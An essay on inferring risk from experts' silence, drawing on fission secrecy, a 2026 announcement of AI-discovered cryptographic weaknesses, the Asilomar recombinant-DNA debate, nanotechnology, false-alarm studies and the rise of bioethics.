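Suppose researchers publish two papers a month on a topic, at random intervals. The chance of six months passing without a paper is about 6 in a million, so a gap of that length almost certainly has a cause. If they publish one paper every five years, the chance of an empty six months is about 90 per cent, so the gap needs no special explanation.

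The next step is to compare possible causes. Flerov might, for example, have begun with a 10 per cent estimate that the Americans had a secret weapons programme. If they had one, there might be an 80 per cent chance that papers on fission would vanish. If they did not, the papers might still vanish because the physicists had gone to work on radar, or because the journals had stopped arriving. If the chance of such an innocent disappearance is 10 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the estimate rises from 10 to 47 per cent. If the chance is 40 per cent, the ratio is 2 and the estimate rises only to 18 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how much the inference depends on ruling out innocent causes.

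An outsider can check for some of these causes. If physicists have all gone to war work, papers on cosmic rays should become scarce along with papers on fission. If a field has dropped a question because it found the answer, a last paper or a review should give it. Published research on fission stopped when the most important questions were still open, such as whether a reactor would work and how much uranium a bomb would need.

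A sudden silence can show that capable people take a possibility seriously, but it does not show how far they have got. German scientists had stopped publishing on fission in 1939, and anyone who inferred that Germany had a uranium project would have been right, but its government decided not to build a bomb.

A steady silence is evidence only to the extent that specialists would otherwise have spoken, which the four links measure. A sudden silence is evidence that something has changed, but its continuation adds almost no further evidence, because a field under secrecy publishes neither alarms nor reassurances and so gives outsiders no coverage in Goldberg's sense. Secrecy can also hide a question completely. Teller raised atmospheric ignition two years after the fission papers had stopped, so there was never a public discussion of it that anyone could have noticed ending.

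### A warning without the evidence

Specialists can also announce that they have found a danger and withhold the details. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These are flaws in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. They do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

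Cryptographers had missed these weaknesses, and for some period before the announcement the people who knew about them did not tell the public. An outsider who trusted the affected systems in November because no cryptographer had raised an alarm would still have had a reasonable argument, since cryptographers pay close attention to one another's systems and try to break them in public.

The statement made the warning public, but left outsiders unable to judge how serious the danger is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive information. The two notices are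 compatible if the danger is serious but some way off, which readers had no means of checking. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher (one that uses the same key to lock and unlock a message). *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is harder to check and may need human experts even when there is a computer-checked proof.

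The July findings did not affect any system in use. A company that published its attacks in detail in July but withheld them in December probably thought the later ones were much more dangerous, as Flerov would have recognised. Both companies have also brought forward their own move to the post-quantum standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Doing so is costly, and they would have little reason to do it for a trivial flaw. The new date also suggests that they expect to have some months to make the move.

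Outsiders can follow the advice to switch without knowing how the attacks work. But they should not be reassured if the two companies announce no further weaknesses, since the companies have now shown that they may delay disclosing weaknesses they know about.

### Secrecy and stigma

Specialists also keep quiet to protect their standing, even when no rule forbids them to speak. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* quotes Szilard's remark that what most scientists really fear is "to make a fool of themselves". Szilard said he had turned to Albert Einstein in 1939 to warn President Roosevelt about German nuclear research because he thought Einstein did not have that fear. He had met the problem in Britain in the mid-1930s, when leading physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he had patented it for the money. They were right that the mechanism he then had in mind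 would not work. Stigma is hard to recognise partly because colleagues who scoff at a warning may also have a sound technical reason.

Fermi's caution is another borderline case. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. If most people in a field share Fermi's idea of caution, they will be slow to warn anyone, even if none of them is afraid to speak or under orders to keep quiet.

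Secrecy usually leaves traces that an outsider can find, such as classification laws, review committees, employment contracts and sometimes well-known researchers who suddenly stop publishing. It often has a beginning and an end. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* quotes the physicist Gaylord Harnwell, who wrote in 1946 that free research in nuclear physics had "ceased abruptly in 1941". APS News (2024) describes a statement, also from 1946, in which the US Army asked for the release of wartime research that would not endanger national security.

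Secrecy also binds only the people who have been given the secrets. Harnwell's colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania started from an official report on the bomb and worked out a good deal more on their own. In 1941 two Soviet physicists, using a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. An outsider who suspects secrecy can therefore ask a competent specialist who has never had access to the secrets.

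Stigma rarely begins on a particular date, so it tends to produce a steady silence that looks just like a lack of interest. The best evidence of stigma is a difference between what people say publicly and what they say anonymously. The researchers who told Joanna Kempner in interviews which topics they avoided are one example, and reluctance to discuss extinction risk from AI may be another. Asking specialists privately can help distinguish stigma from secrecy, because someone who fears ridicule may answer frankly and ask not to be quoted, while someone bound by secrecy will usually decline to answer.

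Secrecy and stigma also affect rebuttals differently. Secrecy suppresses both warnings and reassurances, whereas stigma makes it risky to voice a worry but safe to dismiss one. Where there is stigma, an outsider may find several confident dismissals and no warnings, even if many specialists are privately concerned. The dismissals deserve weight for the calculations or evidence in them, but their number is weak evidence of what the field believes.

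## When a field's silence or calm proved right

Fields were quiet about mirror bacteria, untested chemicals and wartime fission research for reasons that had nothing to do with safety, but specialists also say nothing about many alleged dangers because the dangers are not real. They hear far more worries than they could answer in print, and someone with twenty years' training can often see within minutes that an idea will not work. If most of the worries they pass over are groundless, an outsider who is as calm as they are will usually be right.

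Molecular biologists became calm about genetic engineering only after several years of public alarm, meetings and experiments. Chemists did much less work before deciding that they had nothing to fear from molecular nanotechnology. Neither danger has appeared, but the biologists' calm is much better evidence than the chemists'.

### Biologists raise an alarm about their own work

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They usually cut open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and insert a piece of DNA from another species. They then put the loop into a bacterium, which copies the loop each time it divides. The inserted piece is typically one gene or less, so the result is still almost entirely a bacterium.

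In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. In June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, phoned Berg to object. Berg dismissed the worry at first, as Cobb recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025). But he talked it over with colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

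Until then the field had been casual about germs. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes laboratories where people handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, protected only by a cotton plug. Many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous microbes, and they generally believed that people and microbes had reached a balance that experiments would not easily upset. An outsider who found no warnings from them in 1970 would have learned little, because they had hardly considered the question.

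In January 1973 about 100 scientists reviewed the known viruses that cause tumours in animals and found no evidence that any of them caused cancer in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available information suggested no change in their rate of cancer.

That June, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire learned that a newly discovered enzyme made it easy to join DNA from different sources. On the last morning, they spent about half an hour on the matter and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. They published their request in Science. A committee led by Berg then asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment, though nobody had shown that either could do harm. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA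 from animal viruses to plasmids or to DNA from other viruses.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met for three and a half days at Asilomar in California. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) gave ignorance as their reason for caution. They recommended that most of the work resume behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. The physical barriers ranged from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks and compulsory showers. They relied even more on biological barriers, meaning bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They advised postponing a few experiments, including any with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

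Berg and colleagues also noted that nobody knew how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, or whether added DNA would help or hinder them. They pointed out that molecular biologists do not generally do experiments of that sort and would need to work with people who study infection and microbial ecology. The 2019 workshop that proposed mirror bacteria lacked the same kinds of specialist, but the scientists at Asilomar recorded the gap in their report.

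### What the tests found

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into rules in mid-1976. Most of the work used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and was by then used in laboratories around the world. The risk therefore depended largely on whether foreign DNA could make K-12 dangerous.

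Two British bacteriologists had already presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on such points. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot make it cause disease, as Talbot reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

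Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH also tested one of the feared cases directly. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into a weakened form of K-12. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and the mice did not become infected. Mice did catch the virus when the researchers injected its purified DNA, so the experiment could have revealed a danger if there had been one.

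Some of the most cautious people changed their minds. When Berg's committee called for a pause in 1974, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he argued for tighter restrictions and promised to stop some of his own experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine, he later came to regard work with K-12 as harmless and asked the NIH to ease its rules. Like everyone in the field, he stood to gain from easier rules, but he had publicly committed himself to tighter ones.

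In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment it required for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones, then revised the rules about every three months. By 1983, Talbot wrote, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. The experiments account for only part of the relaxation. The NIH did not propose a formal programme of risk assessment until April 1979, four months after the first large change, so that change must have relied heavily on the Falmouth experts' interpretation of existing knowledge.

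If biologists no longer worry that K-12 with a foreign gene might start an epidemic, their calm is good evidence that it won't. They asked a specific question, ran tests that could have shown a danger, and published the results where outsiders can find them. But their calm is evidence only on that question. The Falmouth consensus covered one laboratory strain, and the NIH held separate meetings on viruses and on microbes that attack plants. The findings on K-12 therefore don't show that adding genes to a dangerous virus is safe.

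### Doubts about the tidy version

Cobb points out that most scientists, and even most molecular biologists, had no part in Asilomar, and that some may not have been interested. It is therefore misleading to describe Asilomar as a whole science stopping to think and making a wise decision.

Francis Crick, who had worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, is his main example. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, Berg described his planned experiments and asked for Crick's opinion, but Crick had none to offer. He never discussed recombinant DNA in public during the years of controversy. Cobb suggests that Crick was preoccupied with a new theory about chromosomes, and that mild criticism of his earlier remarks on social questions had put him off making more. His silence did not mean that he saw no danger, because he told a friend privately that he would be reluctant to put SV40 genes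 into *E. coli*, though he would take the risk with fruit fly genes.

The meeting's membership was also narrow. When one working group proposed detailed safety rules, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with microbes that cause epidemics. They admitted sheepishly that they had too little. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French participants, later regretted the absence of ecologists. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was also absent, and Cobb thinks he would have helped the others understand the threat of deliberate misuse.

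Asilomar dealt with only some of the public's concerns. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* traces European discussion of the risks to a school in Sicily, two years before the New Hampshire conference where many accounts begin. Berg wanted to discuss health hazards there, but the students wanted to argue about the engineering of human beings. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, many members of the public also saw recombinant DNA as the first step towards the redesigned humans that people had hoped for or dreaded in the 1960s. Experiments that fed bacteria to mice could not settle that argument, so biologists' calm about laboratory accidents is not evidence about whether anyone should alter human genes.

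Biologists who feared a restrictive law also had political reasons to want reassurance. In 1977, the year of the Falmouth workshop, members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA. Susan Wright's history *Molecular Politics* covers Falmouth and two similar meetings in a chapter on the politics of risk assessment, followed by a chapter on how legislation was derailed. The same fear was already present at Asilomar. Fredrickson recalls that the scientists there were more determined to reach their own agreement after lawyers spent an evening describing lawsuits and government control.

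These doubts reduce the credit due to the 1975 meeting more than they weaken the later evidence. A wish to avoid legislation may have influenced how experts worded their consensus, but it could not have prevented outbreaks in thousands of laboratories. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the first rules, argues that a fair judge of Asilomar must ignore that none of the feared hazards appeared, because nobody there could have known this. He is right about judging whether the participants acted sensibly, but the uneventful years are among the best evidence on whether biologists are right to be calm now.

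Outsiders also learned of the concern late. Concern among molecular biologists peaked in 1974, and *Asilomar Goes Underground* notes that the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the question in 1976, just as scientists seemed to be reaching agreement. The city council called for a six-month halt at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to experiments that needed the strictest containment. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH rules, with a few additions.

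### Molecular nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines about the size of large molecules that would build things by bonding atoms together one or a few at a time. He thought these "assemblers" could make almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers. He also warned that machines able to feed on ordinary matter outdoors might multiply until they had destroyed the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". The later fear about mirror bacteria is similar, because in both cases nothing in nature would be equipped to stop the spread.

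Chemists were the obvious people to ask about assemblers, but for more than a decade few published a technical assessment of them. The best-known reply came in 2001, when Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, made two objections in Scientific American.

1. Fat fingers: a chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, so an assembler would need several "fingers" to control them all. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, and there would not be room for them.
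2. Sticky fingers: an atom would often bond to the finger that was holding it, and the machine could not let go of it in the right place.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position, much as enzymes do in living cells. The two men continued the argument in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his system would be mechanical and would use neither water nor enzymes. Neither man had an experiment that could settle the question.

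The following year Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal Nanotechnology that grey goo was unlikely to happen by accident. A desktop molecular factory could make the parts for another factory, but it would depend on people for power, raw materials and instructions, so it could not replicate out of control. Someone might still build a free-living replicator on purpose, but that would be difficult and have no commercial use. They thought other kinds of misuse, such as new weapons, deserved more attention.

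#### How advocates and chemists became adversaries

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, compares molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have just died in the hope that future doctors can revive them. He thinks advocates of both wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work. Their media success irritated scientists in neighbouring fields, some of whom wrongly suspected that it was also bringing in a lot of money. The advocates were also dismissive of those fields, although they needed recruits and funding from them.

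The neighbouring scientists then tried to keep the advocates out. Most of Muehlhauser's detailed evidence for this concerns cryonics and comes from a supporter who may be biased. By this supporter's account, specialists in the biology of freezing changed a professional society's bylaws to block new members with links to cryonics, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The evidence on nanotechnology is weaker. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Drexler and focused on more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, but officials could have chosen that work on its merits. Muehlhauser himself says that doubts about whether assemblers were feasible may entirely explain why so few scientists took them up.

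Hostility of this kind makes a field's reaction harder to interpret. Suppose an outsider thinks a warning has a 10 per cent chance of being correct, and chemists have an 80 per cent chance of scorning a mistaken warning. If chemists judge warnings purely on the evidence, they might have only a 10 per cent chance of scorning a correct one, and their scorn would lower the outsider's estimate to about 1.4 per cent. If they dislike the people giving the warning so much that they have a 60 per cent chance of scorning even a correct one, the estimate falls only to about 7.7 per cent.

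#### Right, but for what reason?

Four decades after Drexler's book, nobody has built an assembler and no replicator has escaped. This is consistent with the chemists' judgement, but it is a weak test because hardly anyone has tried to build an assembler. Muehlhauser found that the idea had never attracted significant funding. The molecular biologists faced a stronger test, because the mouse experiments could have proved them wrong.

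Chemists' general knowledge still deserves some weight. They know that a loose atom readily reacts with whatever is next to it, and that getting even one reaction to go as planned can take a lot of work. That was a good reason to think assemblers were a long way off, but a weaker reason to think them impossible, since Smalley's best-known objections were to a design that Drexler disowned. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such manufacturing might work.

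The most useful argument about grey goo came from Drexler and Phoenix, and it was more about how factories are designed than how atoms behave. An outsider who followed the chemists in not worrying in 1990 would have been right in practice, but would have had trouble finding a published argument to check.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Two cases cannot show how often a calm field is right. The nearest thing to a count comes from a dispute about the precautionary principle, which holds that authorities may act against a suspected danger before anyone has proved it. Critics say this leads to needless regulation. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, but accepted only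 four of them as false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner later set out the method and the full list in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took "high confidence" from a scale used in climate assessments, where it begins at 67 per cent. For each case they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews. If they found neither, they searched the journals.

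| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There is evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The hazard or exposure is uncertain, or experts dispute the evidence | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics dismissed one harm and overlooked another | 7 | Nuclear power |
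| Risk-risk trade-off | Acting against one risk creates another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | The case meets both conditions | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were the warning labels that the United States required on saccharin, its long reluctance to approve food irradiation, its 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a blight returned, and its 1976 campaign against swine flu.

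In the swine flu case, the experts spoke up and were wrong. A new strain made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and its timing fitted several theories about when epidemics occur. The experts whom President Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December the government had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time.

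Calm about food irradiation was well founded, even though few good studies supported it. The US Food and Drug Administration reviewed more than 400 toxicological studies on animals and found only five that met 1980 standards and could support a finding of safety on their own. Later reviews agreed that irradiated food was safe to eat.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and colleagues labelled many highly uncertain risks as real although nobody had demonstrated any harm. He says, for example, that they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. He also says they counted a risk as real because a company had contaminated its own product. This seems to fit the benzene found in Perrier water, which is on their list of real risks even though finding benzene in the bottles does not show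 there was enough to hurt anyone.

This is a strong objection to the figure of 28 real risks. It does not show that there were far more than four false alarms, because many of the cases that Cox disputes might belong with the 32 that are still undecided. Hansen and Tickner accept that their sorting was partly subjective and that other researchers might get somewhat different numbers.

The count is also hard for an outsider to use because its definition of a false alarm leaves out alarms that regulators did not act on. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so most people would call that a false alarm, but the count excludes it because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The four accepted false alarms are 5 per cent of the 88 cases. If all eleven unregulated alarms were also false, the share would be 17 per cent, and if the 32 unresolved cases were false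 too, it would be 53 per cent. The true share for these 88 cases could lie almost anywhere between 5 and 53 per cent, even if every risk labelled real was real.

The list is also incomplete. It includes genetically modified organisms but omits the 1976 NIH rules on recombinant DNA, although there is a good case that the strict containment of E. coli K-12 meets both conditions.

### Why these collections give no base rate

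An outsider would most like to know how often a danger that a field ignores turns out to be real. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, meaning real dangers on which nobody acted in time. Their 88 cases cannot support this conclusion. Most came from four works, and people had put the cases forward because they thought regulators had overreacted. The cases had also attracted much attention, whereas the outsider is asking about dangers that specialists have ignored.

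Hansen and Tickner's chapter appears in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a European Environment Agency collection of ignored warnings that has the opposite bias. For the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable, so every case study in it was a false negative.

Forgotten warnings are a bigger problem than either bias, because they leave no record to collect. Suppose that scientists ignore 1,000 warnings, of which 20 are correct. When harm follows, people look for someone who predicted it, so historians might recover 15 of the 20. They have little reason to look for mistaken warnings and might find 10 of the 980. Of the 25 warnings in their collection, 60 per cent would be correct, compared with 2 per cent of all the ignored warnings. A collection can also understate how often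 warnings are correct, because if a harm is slow or spread thinly over many people, nobody may ever connect it with the person who warned of it.

The best evidence for trusting a field's silence is especially likely to be missing. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, suggests that genetic engineering may be the best-documented technology ever to come out of a laboratory. It is so well documented partly because people fought over it in public. If a biologist mentions a worry over lunch and a colleague quickly shows that it is unfounded, the field's later silence is justified, but neither of them is likely to write the conversation down.

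The 10 per cent starting estimate in the earlier worked examples is still an assumption, because neither collection can supply a measured rate. A better study would choose its warnings before anyone knew how they turned out. For example, researchers could take every letter alleging a new hazard that a few leading journals printed over ten years and find out what became of each one. Such a sample would include the 1992 letter about mirror bacteria, along with the letters that nobody remembers. The study would still miss any worry that never reached a journal.

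## How a neglected danger acquires a field

A danger that no discipline studies can acquire a field when a few people start working on it and find money and recruits. After ten or twenty years, the subject may have professors, journals and a place in the curriculum. From then on, silence from its specialists is more reassuring than silence was before, because someone is studying the danger. But outsiders may also infer that the danger must be real, since so many clever people would not otherwise spend their careers on it. Whether that inference is right depends on how fields get started.

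### Movements, boundaries and territory

Before co-writing the 2010 paper on undone science, Scott Frickel worked with Neil Gross on how new fields and schools of thought arise. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005) defines these movements as collective efforts to pursue research programmes against resistance from other scholars. It draws four propositions from case histories, including some of movements that failed.

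1. Complaint: a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies of the day.
2. Resources: it is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to funding, jobs and prestige.
3. Recruitment: it does better the more places it has, such as laboratories, conferences and graduate departments, where members can spend time with possible recruits.
4. Framing: its success depends on members presenting their ideas in ways that fit the concerns of the scholars they want to win over.

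Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that these generalisations describe helpful conditions but don't explain how particular institutions and networks changed particular fields. The fourth, about whether an idea fits scholars' concerns, is also hard to test, because the usual evidence of fit is that scholars adopted the idea. And a neglected danger may meet no resistance at first, because hardly anyone has thought of it.

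Resistance tends to start when newcomers ask for authority or money. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) describes how scientists publicly separate their work from what they consider non-science. Gieryn thought this helped them gain authority and career opportunities, deny both to "pseudoscientists", and keep politicians out of research. Chemists' treatment of Drexler's supporters was probably boundary-work of this kind. Gieryn's later *Cultural Boundaries of Science* examines disputes over phrenology, cold fusion and organic farming, and finds no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from everything else. The label "unscientific" therefore tells an outsider little by itself. The reasons behind it can still be good, as they were for cold fusion, which many laboratories tried and failed to reproduce.

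In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott studied how professions compete for jurisdiction, meaning control over a kind of work. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* (2008), he argued that any occupation can obtain a licence or write a code of ethics, but only one with a body of abstract knowledge can redefine its problems, "defend them from interlopers, and seize new problems". A review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, describes the problems that professions fight over as solvable ones. This may help explain why some dangers stay neglected, since no profession gains much by claiming a danger that nobody yet knows how to study.

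### How American doctors lost medical ethics

Doctors in the United States had jurisdiction over medical ethics for many decades but did little work on it. They generally took ethics to mean doing competently what was best for the patient. From the 1960s, new treatments such as heart transplants raised questions that this view did not answer. So did scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Muehlhauser, who consulted several histories of the subject, writes that most of the profession regarded ethical analysis as a distraction from practising medicine, though he warns that his summary may be substantially wrong.

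He finds the best explanation in Baker's *Before Bioethics* (2013). From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association declined to make authoritative statements on ethics and left each physician to interpret its published principles. Baker compares the result to Prohibition, when cola makers filled the gap in the market left by the ban on alcohol.

In 1960, medicine was the obvious discipline to judge whether experiments on patients were ethical, but its main professional body had chosen not to judge such questions. An outsider could reasonably have expected doctors to object if the experiments were unethical, but the members of a discipline can leave a question alone even when it clearly falls within their field.

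Theologians and philosophers began to work on bioethics full time. The Hastings Center opened in 1969 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation and others. Its founders expected to employ four or five people at most, but they soon needed more. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University, which within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. *Society's Choices* (National Academies, 1995) describes the two centres as the main source of academic bioethics in the country. It also notes that medical schools, surprisingly, began to appoint philosophers and theologians to teach ethics.

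By the time government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists had done enough work to be seen as the experts. Tom Beauchamp of the Georgetown institute was the main author of the Belmont Report (1978), which set out principles for research on human beings. He also wrote a textbook with James Childress, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, organised around autonomy, doing no harm, doing good, and justice. Bioethicists could apply these principles to any new treatment, which gave them the kind of abstract knowledge Abbott thought a profession needs. Baker says there had been no market for medical ethics textbooks while schools did not require the subject, so instructors who began to teach it used this one.

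Hospitals changed quickly too, by setting up ethics committees. A survey reported in 1983 found them in 4.3 per cent of more than 400 hospitals. A presidential commission then published a model law for establishing them, and by 1985 the share was 60 per cent, though the two figures may not be comparable.

#### How much did medical schools change?

Baker illustrates the takeover with two figures. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and by 1984, he says, 84 per cent did. The first figure seems sound, but the second is probably a misreading. *Bioethics Education*, an encyclopedia article, traces the 84 per cent to a 1985 study of schools that taught some form of "human values" in the first two years, and *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) describes it the same way. That teaching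 may not have been compulsory or a course in ethics. The table adds counts for 1982 from *Teaching Ethics in the Health Care Setting Part I* and for the latest year from *Ethics Education in U.S. Allopathic Medical Schools* (Jarvis, Meltzer and colleagues, 2023).

| Year | Schools counted | Ethics teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 94 | None required a course |
| 1974 | 107 | 97 taught it in some form; 6 required some exposure |
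| 1982 | 127 | 126 had courses that included it; 38 required a course |
| 1985 | Those that replied | 84% taught "human values" in the first two years |
| 1989 | 127 | 43 required a separate course |
| 2000 | 125 | 46 required a separate course; 104 covered it within another required course |
| 2023 | 61 | 54 required an introductory course |

Required courses therefore spread from no school to about a third of schools in 17 years, which is fast for a curriculum but much slower than Baker's figures imply. The 2023 result may be too high, because the researchers wrote to 157 schools and those with an ethics course had more reason to reply. Part of the growth also came because the body that accredits American medical schools began in 1985 to require teaching on ethical subjects. A dean could add a course to comply, without thinking it important.

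#### Why Europe was different

New medical technology was as disruptive in Europe as in America, so Baker thinks it can't explain why bioethics began in America. His explanation is that European medical societies had kept their authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the rules for euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no part in any major decision. In Britain, the National Health Service secretly reserved scarce dialysis machines for younger patients, with little protest from bioethicists.

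The comparison supports Baker's explanation, but it covers few countries, and they may have differed in other ways, such as how much foundations would fund. The British case also shows that keeping a subject within a profession does not guarantee public debate about it. Teaching ethics does not require a new profession either. A 1991 study found that 15 of Canada's 16 medical schools taught medical ethics, and nearly all of them used physicians to teach it.

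### What money can and cannot do

Muehlhauser estimates that American bioethics cost its funders $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. They paid for obvious things such as centres, fellowships, workshops and courses, and he thinks they "got lucky" with the results. The John A. Hartford Foundation followed a similar plan for geriatrics, the medical care of old people, and by 2012 had made 560 grants worth $451 million. It also helped to get questions about old age into licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject. Geriatrics grew, but the change was less dramatic than in bioethics and cost far more. The early bioethicists had the advantage of taking up a subject that doctors had neglected, just before courts and officials needed somebody to consult.

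Researchers can also get results quickly in a neglected subject. When conservative foundations backed the economic analysis of law in the 1970s and 1980s, few people had tried it. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled "an open field begging for people to do great work", and once had an article accepted four days after thinking of it. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended economics seminars run by Henry Manne, one of the field's organisers. Funders could pay for the seminars, but the discoveries were easy because lawyers had neglected economics.

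Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment looked for patterns in ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology, from fusion power to RNA vaccines. For each year of a field's history, they recorded which of 29 possibly helpful factors were present. They also judged when, if ever, the field became self-sustaining, meaning it could attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. Eight of the ten became self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. The quickest took five years and the slowest, lab-grown meat, took 63.

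All eight fields that became self-sustaining first had funding that tolerated a high risk of failure, some for more than ten years. The other two had such funding for a decade or more and still depended on a small group. Such funding therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. The successful fields often lacked a prestigious advocate. This does not quite contradict Frickel and Gross, whose first proposition is about whether a movement emerges, not whether it lasts.

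The two fields that failed were Drexler's kind of nanotechnology and a programme to repair the damage of ageing. Both met opposition from mainstream scientists, and neither had an early prototype. All eight successful fields had prototypes and were free of such opposition by the time they became self-sustaining. Snodin treats this as weak evidence. He and Kinniment usually spent only 10 to 20 hours on a field, and the same person judged both the factors and the year of success. The two failures they picked may also have been unusually ambitious.

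If prototypes do matter, people who study a danger are at a disadvantage compared with inventors. A working prototype of a mirror bacterium, for example, would be the danger itself. Researchers on such dangers have to persuade funders with calculations, experiments on harmless parts of the problem, or evidence from accidents.

### Does a growing field show that its danger is real?

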